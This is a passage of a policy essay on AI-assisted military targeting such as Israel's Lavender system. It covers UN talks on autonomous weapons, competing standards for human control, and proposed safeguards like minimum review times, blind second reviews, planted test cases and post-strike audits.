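The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The convention has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. By March 2026, a group of government experts had been meeting on autonomous weapons for nine years, according to a Stop Killer Robots event notice on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In November 2023, before anyone had reported on Lavender, states gave the group its latest task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument".

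The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, examines its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition has three parts:

- The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result.
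- It can do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The definition does not specify how thorough human intervention must be. An officer who approves a name therefore counts as intervening, even if he takes 20 seconds and checks only that a voice is male. This approval step, which made the reports alarming, places Lavender outside the definition.

Sari points out, however, that the new wording may cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated", under which a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network, one sensor may find a possible target, a program may assess it and any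 of several weapons may attack it, and the roles can change from one attack to the next. The group's chair said the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

He also notes that the definition depends on what a combination of tools can do. Suppose a military has connected a program that scores people, a program that tracks their phones and an armed drone, but always asks an officer to approve before the drone fires. If the software would work just as well without the officer, the combination can arguably attack without him, and his approval is only a practice that the military could drop. No reports suggest that the Israeli tools were connected in this way. If the military had accepted the proposal to send the highest-scoring targets straight to the aircraft, the result would have been much closer to an autonomous weapon, although Lavender itself would not have changed.

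### The argument for joining the two subjects, and for separating them

Human Rights Watch accepts that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons, but both it and Stop Killer Robots have criticised them while campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Gaza is useful to them mainly as a warning about human approval. For years, governments had answered worries about military AI by promising to keep a human in the loop, but B. described a process in which the human added almost nothing.

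After the November 2026 conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". Her phrase is broad enough to include Lavender, although her statement about the conference did not mention Gaza. The phrase also blurs the distinction between autonomous weapons and the many AI programs in the targeting cycle that never control a weapon, which matters when drafting a treaty.

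There are good reasons to keep the subjects separate. Armies now use software for nearly everything they do before an attack, from translating phone calls to drawing maps. A weapons treaty that covered all of it would be very hard to draft and even harder to verify. It would also give military powers that already resist rules on autonomous weapons another reason to refuse.

Autonomous weapons and tools like Lavender also need different safeguards. Nobody reviews the particular target just before an autonomous weapon strikes, so rules must limit in advance where the weapon operates, for how long and against what. With a tool like Lavender, a person reviews the target before the strike, so rules must cover the evidence that person sees. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons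 that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. Lavender works only with profiles of people, but the ban would not have affected any strike on a man whom an officer had approved as a target. The paper does not mention Gaza or Lavender, which is reasonable because it concerns a different kind of system.

According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that researches arms and conflict, governments used to discuss military AI mostly in debates about autonomous weapons, but since 2023 they have paid growing attention to it as a separate subject. The Lavender reports appeared in 2024, so they may have encouraged this shift but could not have started it.

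Separation would make any future treaty easy to evade. A state could take a weapon that selects its own targets, add an officer who presses "approve" every 20 seconds, and argue that the treaty no longer applies. Negotiators could prevent this by defining human intervention, without regulating every military database. If the definition required an informed decision about the particular target, approval by an officer who knew only a score and the sound of a voice would not exempt the system. The reports from Gaza are better evidence for such a definition than for treating Lavender as a weapon.

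### Three standards for human involvement

Negotiators, campaigners and the US government have used different phrases for the human role they want to preserve. The table applies each phrase to the check that B. described.

| Standard | Main users and subject | Would a 20-second check of a target's sex satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many states, for the use of force | No, unless somebody else examined whether the man was a militant |
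| Appropriate levels of human judgment | US Department of Defense, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Possibly, since the phrase is flexible and concerns mainly the design of weapons |
| Context-appropriate human judgment and control | UN negotiators, for lethal autonomous weapons | Probably not for a man at home with his family, but the wording does not cover Lavender |

No treaty defines "meaningful human control". Supporters of the term usually mean that a person understands what the system does, has the relevant information, has time to think and can really refuse. B.'s own control did not meet this standard. But the term does not specify whose control counts, so the military could fairly point to any colleague who had studied the evidence before B. saw the name.

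The American phrase, from Directive 3000.09, is mainly a rule for designers, who must build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and when to use a missile that then finds its own target.

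Lavender would probably not fall under the directive even if the United States owned it, because it is not a weapon. The directive would apply to a guided bomb that an officer sent to a marked man's house, but the bomb could meet the standard because people would choose the house and the bomb would only follow the coordinates. The standard requires only that the design allow people to exercise judgment, so a system that lets officers check the intelligence behind a target satisfies it even if none of them do. Abraham's sources said officers were not required to look at the raw intelligence, which suggests that at least some of them could have.

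A separate part of the directive requires the people who operate such weapons to comply with the law of war and relevant treaties, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). B.'s check would be more likely to fail under this requirement than under the phrase about judgment, because the law requires someone to have evidence that the target is a militant.

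The UN phrase combines the American word "judgment" with the campaigners' word "control", and says the right amount depends on the context. Delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Context can lower the standard as well as raise it. A ship's crew with an incoming missile ten seconds away has no time to study a file, but an officer with seven hours before a planned strike on a family home does, and should be held to a much higher standard under the same phrase.

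The July 2026 draft was more specific. The ICRC said the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control included four practical measures for carrying out the requirement, and urged states to keep that level of detail. But states disagree about whether such language adds anything to existing law. When the group adopted its report, Turkey said, according to a UN transcript, that it understood references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On Turkey's reading, such references could not make a 20-second approval unlawful if existing law allowed it.

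None of the standards sets a minimum time for a check, but they differ in who decides whether the check was good enough. "Appropriate" leaves this largely to the military that uses the weapon, while "meaningful" gives outsiders more room to judge. This is one reason campaigners prefer "meaningful", and some governments are likely to resist it for the same reason.

### The text that states adopted in September 2026

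Support for negotiating a treaty grew before the final meetings. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. They continued to work on it in a session from 2 to 6 March 2026, which Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes as the approach to the final stretch. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. Those 66 are just over half, enough to win a vote but far short of consensus.

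The United States and Russia then obtained large changes to the text on the last day of the September session. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. Diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after the UN switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

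They removed language requiring autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and a provision that would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. IANS reports that Human Rights Watch found the final version had also lost its references to explainability and traceability, which mean being able to understand how a system reached a targeting decision and to establish who was responsible. The ICRC had listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the requirements states had to keep.

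The deleted provision on human review would have done little about the practice described in the Gaza reports. It belonged to a text on autonomous weapons, so it would not have covered Lavender. B. also did review the targets that software had identified, and a few seconds spent listening to a voice could count as a review unless the provision also specified what one must include.

Explainability and traceability could have made more difference in a comparable case. An officer who can see that a program marked a man because of his calls to a rescue station can check that reason. A traceability rule could also require a military to keep approval records that would settle the dispute over B.'s account of 20-second approvals.

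The adopted report still contains a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a UN committee preparing the November conference that the group had adopted the report by consensus after three intensive years. Sari calls the result a significant diplomatic breakthrough because states had never before agreed on the elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

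### The review conference of November 2026

States met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to begin those negotiations. Løvold (2026) openly favours new rules, but his account of the conference, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the changing proposals in enough detail to show where a treaty lost support.

| Point in the week | Wording under discussion |
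|---|---|
| First days | Negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
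| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had supported the 2028 proposal, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the Monday. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and Russia objected even to the version that left open whether the instrument would be binding. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text alongside Russia, although in his account it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate" at the end.

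States therefore agreed to keep working on an instrument without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Either of the two powers can still block a binding result. Ziegler, who teaches international law in Lausanne, calls the outcome a minimal consensus. Løvold concludes that states that want real protection will have to seek it in another forum.

Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions left forums that required consensus and negotiated treaties among willing states, in 1997 and 2008. Israel, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could set a standard for its members and perhaps put some pressure on other countries, but it would probably not bind the Israeli military. It would also leave out target-recommendation systems, unless its drafters chose a wider definition than the one from September.

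### Resolutions and declarations on military AI

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but its resolutions on weapons are recommendations. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 votes to 3. The first vote came more than three months before the Lavender reports, so most governments already considered the subject urgent when the reports appeared.

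A second series of resolutions, on AI in the military domain, fits Lavender much better because it is not limited to weapons. The 2025 resolution authorised a three-day meeting of states in 2026 to discuss the dangers and possible next steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States, which had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of the technology and voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States objected to international rules as such, and its objection had no visible connection with the evidence about Gaza. Israel's vote alone does not show how far its own experience influenced its decision.

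Governments have also discussed military AI more broadly at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, which Spain hosted in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

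*Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*, from the American foreign policy institute CFR, argues that other countries should not worry too much about whether the great powers take part in the summits, because the meetings can still help smaller states build expertise and agree on rules. This is sensible advice for a country about to buy a targeting system. It could, for example, ask the seller how an analyst sees the reasons for a recommendation, before its officers get used to working without them. But a declaration that the main users of military AI have not signed can do little to change how they approve targets now.

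The General Assembly and the summits discuss systems like Lavender but produce no binding rules. The Geneva talks might one day produce a binding protocol, but they concern a category of systems that excludes Lavender. The reports from Gaza gave all of these forums a vivid example, but it is hard to identify a provision that exists because of them. The UN special committee that criticised Israel's AI-assisted targeting in November 2024 did name the conflict, but it was investigating Israeli practices, not drafting rules for other armies.

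### The American directive and the war with Iran

The published version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, a deadline that fell no later than 28 September. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, when the Washington Post described the changes in Geneva. Congress has meanwhile considered its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved some on AI and autonomous weapons.

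Yu repeats the newspaper's observation that the 2023 directive contains safeguards similar to the ones American diplomats helped remove from the UN text. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because a government can follow a rule at home but refuse to make it an international obligation so that it stays free to change it. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that Washington regularly prefers voluntary guidelines when it wants to preserve a military advantage, and had done the same with cyber and space weapons. But if the new directive drops the requirement for appropriate human judgment, the deletions in Geneva will look like an early sign of a change in American policy.

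The war with Iran made the subject more pressing in Washington. The Post had earlier reported that the US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Yu then cites Israel's heavy reliance on AI in Gaza as a second example of a technology already in use. The cases are comparable in that both militaries used software to find targets at a pace that people working by hand could hardly have matched. The US military's 1,000 targets identified in a day exceed the roughly 750 a day that the Israeli air force struck in the first two days of its own war.

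The number of targets cannot show that American officers approved them in seconds, just as 37,000 names could not show that Israeli officers did. Fifty people could review 1,000 targets in one ten-hour shift and spend half an hour on each. Many targets in a war between states are also likely to be objects such as radar stations, which take less work to verify than a man's membership of an armed group. To draw a closer parallel with Lavender, critics would need testimony or records about what American reviewers looked at before approving a strike.

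## What would make human approval a real check?

Civilian governments also rely on human approval to make software acceptable, often without testing whether the approval works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on fields such as criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds two flaws in all three approaches. People usually cannot do the checking they are assigned, and the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool look safe.

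### The task and the blame

Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. London police overseeing a live facial recognition system believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were.

The Gaza testimony only partly fits this argument. The officials in Green's examples tried to judge the software's output and did it badly, whereas B. hardly tried. His check is closer to the "rubber stamping" that Green expects when a law restricts only fully automated decisions, because any nominal human step then satisfies the law. But Green's argument still matters for improving that check. An officer cannot tell whether a score of 83 is right if the program has weighed hundreds of features, but he may well be able to tell whether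 an intercepted conversation shows a man taking orders from a Hamas commander. A reform is therefore more likely to work if it has him judge the conversation rather than the score.

Green's point about legitimacy fits the case better. He describes agencies that praise a program for outperforming people, then answer critics by pointing to the person who has the last word. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision of its program for assessing job seekers but also called it a mere "second opinion". The IDF says on its web page that Habsora and Lavender reduce errors in intelligence analysis, and answers doubts about them by pointing to the analyst. Both claims can be true, since a tool can help an analyst and still need checking. But the analyst is a safeguard only if he actually checks the tool's output, and the military has published no figures that would show whether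 he does.

Green also warns that blame moves down to the people who operate the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Early news coverage mainly blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters.

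An analyst like B. could end up in the same position. If the air force killed the wrong man, the analyst's approval would be on file, while the officer who lowered the threshold might never have seen the man's name. No one has reported this happening so far, since the military denies that the practice existed and has not publicly blamed an analyst for it. Not every officer lacked control, however. One of Abraham's sources said he had personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes of alleged junior militants. Applying Elish's concept to him would excuse him too easily if he could have refused or asked for more evidence.

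### A minimum time and a daily cap

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours can check 14,400 people a day if they spend 20 seconds on each person, or 160 if they spend 30 minutes. The last column of the table shows how many reviewers it would take to check 429 people a day, the average number of targets of all kinds that the air force struck in the first five weeks.

| Minimum time per person | People ten reviewers can check in a day | Reviewers needed for 429 people |
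|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 14,400 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 960 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 480 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 160 | 27 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 54 |

A minimum review time would address the haste that B. described. The software could block an approval until the time had passed, while letting the officer reject a name at once. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, recommends a similar measure called "tactical patience", in which armed forces slow down at certain points to preserve time for deliberation. It doesn't specify how many minutes this should take.

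An officer can get around a minimum review time by opening the file and waiting for the timer to run out. Any fixed minimum may also become the normal review time, even for hard cases. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection gradually weakens as states accept less human judgment, and a five-minute rule could have that effect if everybody came to regard it as sufficient.

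A daily cap is more flexible than a half-hour minimum. If each officer may approve no more than 16 people a day, ten officers can approve 160, as they could under the minimum, but they can spend ten minutes on a clear file and two hours on a doubtful one. Superiors also gain nothing by shouting for more targets once an officer has reached the cap. If the "dozens" of people B. checked each day meant 36, a cap of 16 would have cut his approvals by more than half.

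The cap's effect depends on whether it counts every review or only approvals. If it counts every review, each rejection leaves the unit with one fewer possible target, and superiors may come to resent officers who reject people. If it counts only approvals, an officer can move on to another name after a rejection, but a long list of bad names may leave him too little time for each. Neither version makes him read anything, and at 20 seconds each he could approve his 16 people in under six minutes. Commanders could also get around the cap by bringing in untrained staff, each with their own allowance.

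### Evidence and written reasons

Abraham's sources said they did not have to look at the raw intelligence, but the ICRC recommends that users check a program's output against all other reasonably available intelligence and never rely on it alone. It also asks developers to build screens that let users challenge the output and that show how much weight each input carried and how current the data are, without overwhelming them.

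Knowing the age of the data would especially help officers catch the errors that B. called the most common. Another of Abraham's sources said people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war, gave them to a friend or a wife, or lost them. If the screen showed that analysts had last confirmed a phone's owner eight months earlier, the officer would know to check first who had the phone now.

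Green cites several studies in which explanations made people trust a program's advice more, even when it was wrong, and showing them how a model worked made them worse at finding its errors. In the Israeli experiment on targeting software, however, explanations led soldiers to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Whether explanations help may depend on what they show. A line such as "frequently changes phones" explains the score but is barely evidence of membership, whereas an officer can compare a transcript or an informant's report with what he knows about the man.

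Reading such material takes most of the half hour. The step becomes a formality if the officer opens the file without reading it, or reads only a summary written by another program. Even an officer who reads it carefully depends on what the file contains, and Human Rights Watch found that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza use "faulty data and inexact approximations".

Officers would find it harder to skip reading the evidence if they had to write down why they believe the man belongs to an armed group and cite at least one piece of evidence other than the score. If each reason took five minutes to write, ten reviewers would get through 137 people a day instead of 160. The requirement would have slowed the officer who added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative far more, because he would have needed about 100 hours to write the reasons.

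Some civilian agencies require staff to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval only when they override the algorithm. Green lists this among the practices that still need evaluation. For a list of people to attack, this arrangement would be dangerous because it would make approving a name easier than rejecting it. The officer should have to explain each approval but be able to reject a name with a word or two.

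Written reasons easily become standard phrases. Officers who already copied hundreds of names from one system to another could also copy a sentence. Supervisors can search for identical wording, but software can now vary it, so supervisors would need to compare some of the reasons with the evidence cited.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the score

The authorised intelligence officer, who already has to approve an analyst's proposal, would be a stronger check if he reached his own conclusion before seeing the analyst's conclusion or Lavender's marking. Green reports that in some experiments people work better with an algorithm when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This would address the reported instruction to treat Lavender's marking essentially as an order, since the officer would not know the marking when he reached his conclusion.

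If every file a reviewer sees comes from Lavender, he knows what the program concluded even when the score is hidden. The unit would have to mix in files on people whom Lavender had not marked. With one such file for every marked person, each marked person would require 90 minutes of work, with half an hour each for the first review, the second review and the extra file. Ten reviewers could then handle about 53 marked people a day. Officers would also be invading the privacy of people whom nobody suspects.

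The second reviewer also needs separate evidence, which is harder to find on a shared network. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an article about the war with Iran, Colonel Rotem Bashi praises a network in which "everyone is holding the same system with the same data". Shared data helps a pilot and a headquarters work together, but it does not give a second reviewer separate evidence.

Two officers in the same room can turn the blind review into a formality by asking each other what they thought. The rules must also cover disagreements. If a senior officer can simply choose the answer that yields a target, the second review will rarely stop a strike. Under a safer rule, the person stays unapproved as a target until somebody finds new evidence.

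### Test cases, logs and audits

The early sample tested Lavender, but nobody has reported a test of the officers who reviewed its output. The ICRC recommends testing how users interact with such tools, including whether they rely on them too much. Green would require experiments before an agency adopts a program, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will use it, and monitoring afterward.

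Planted test cases could provide the monitoring. Supervisors would mix in files that look ordinary but have known answers, such as altered versions of old files on men who later proved to be civilians. The system must block these names from reaching the air force. If one file in 20 were a test, ten reviewers handling 160 files a day between them would see eight tests daily. If they caught 70 percent of the planted civilians, supervisors would know that rate to within about nine percentage points either way after 100 tests, which would take about 13 days. Collecting 100 tests for a single officer would take 125 working days, so the method can reveal a careless unit much sooner than a careless individual.

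The tests are worthless if they are too easy. B. would probably have had a perfect score on a set in which every planted civilian was a woman. Supervisors would need to include the harder-to-catch mistakes that Abraham's sources described, such as a brother with a militant's old phone or a rescue worker whose calls resemble a fighter's. The tests would also need to include some militants, or an officer could pass by rejecting everybody.

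The software can record review times and rejections automatically, so keeping logs would take almost no time. A supervisor could use them to check whether reviews became shorter on days when officers had lowered the threshold, even though they should become longer. Green recommends tracking how often staff override an algorithm, but warns against treating frequent overrides as proof of good oversight, because people often override the wrong cases.

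An officer can meet a quota for rejections without checking anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are false positives, and an officer whose superiors expect him to reject ten percent picks 100 names at random. On average he removes ten false positives and 90 militants, which leaves 90 false positives among 900 people. His log shows the expected rejection rate, but the error rate is still ten percent. Supervisors therefore need to read the logs together with the results of the planted tests.

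The logs should also include every change to the threshold, the definition of a militant and the rules for approval, with the name of whoever ordered it. Otherwise, investigators would have a precise record of an analyst's 20-second review but no record of the decision to accept reviews that short, which would make Elish's problem worse.

Audits after strikes would restore a check that Abraham's sources said the military had dropped for junior militants. An auditor would establish who died, whether the marked man was among them and whether he was a militant, then check the file for what the reviewer could have noticed. The ICRC wants such audits to examine how reliable the software was and how users responded to it. It also wants a process for suspending a tool until its developers have fixed and retested it.

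War can make a tool less reliable because, as the ICRC points out, training data may quickly lose their value once fighting begins. Sariel's book listed frequent changes of phone or address as signs of a militant, but bombing and displacement after October 2023 forced many civilians to change both. Audits could have shown whether Lavender had begun mislabeling displaced people as militants.

Thorough audits take a lot of time. If ten reviewers approved 160 people in a day and the air force attacked them all, auditing one strike in 20 for ten hours each would take 80 hours, as long as the original reviews. An audit is a formality if it only confirms that the bomb destroyed the building, or if auditors count every dead man as a militant. Audits also come too late for the people in the house that was hit, so their value depends on whether someone outside the targeting unit can stop the next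 strikes.

Combining several of these measures would be practical. With a half-hour review, a five-minute written reason, a half-hour second review and one test file in 20, ten reviewers could process about 70 people a day. Covering 429 people a day would take about 61 reviewers, a fraction of the Targets Administrative Division's staff. That estimate excludes audits and any files added to hide the score.

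### Whether to use the list at all

Better reviews cannot fully compensate for a bad list. The half-hour review that leaves 30 false positives in every 1,000 names at a ten percent error rate would leave three at one percent. A tool's technical performance therefore matters a great deal for lists of people, although the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgment.

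Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they decide how to supervise it. They would have to produce evidence that the algorithm is accurate and that people can oversee it, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve the plan. Where a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, he would leave the decision to people alone. Deciding whether a policeman or an unpaid helper counts as a Hamas fighter needs discretion, and a single sample of several hundred people is weak evidence that Lavender was trustworthy. A parliamentary committee could examine an army's plan in secret, since the army could not publish every detail in wartime.

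In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) go further and call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. A halt would be easier to understand than eight separate safeguards and harder to turn into a formality. But it would not guarantee careful work, because units in Gaza that compiled their target lists by hand also lowered their standards.

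### When a threat is urgent

Slower reviews can lead to deaths. Ynet reports that the Israeli air force uses a system called Tashan to identify missile launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire. A launcher's crew may be able to reload or drive away within minutes, and the next missile could kill people while an officer waits for a half-hour timer. Schmitt noted that a launcher also takes little time to verify.

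A man at home with his family is seldom such a case. Abraham's sources said the military routinely chose to bomb suspected militants in houses where no military activity took place. One called the junior men "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting. Officers can also examine whether a man is a militant days before he comes home, leaving only his location and the people around him to check just before the strike.

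This reply has weak points. A man at home can direct a rocket unit by phone or be due to join an attack the next morning. He may also disappear for weeks if the air force misses one chance. Reviewing people in advance takes time too. Ten reviewers who each spent half an hour per person would need 231 eight-hour days to get through 37,000 names, so they may not yet have reviewed the man who comes home tonight.

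The hardest problem is that junior militants who matter little individually can matter a great deal as a group. If the air force had killed several thousand of them before Israeli troops entered Gaza, fewer soldiers might have died, even if none of those militants posed an urgent threat while at home. Nobody has published an estimate of how many soldiers' lives the fast approvals saved, so it is impossible to weigh those lives against the deaths of misidentified men and their families. But the need to strike many targets before an invasion is a reason to assign more reviewers beforehand, and it supports a 20-second check only if the military could not find enough of them.

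An exception for urgent threats is necessary, but officers could easily overuse it. One of Abraham's sources said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", and on that view every target would count as urgent. To use the exception, an officer should have to state what attack he expects and when. Auditors could examine those approvals first and compare the stated urgency with the time of the strike.
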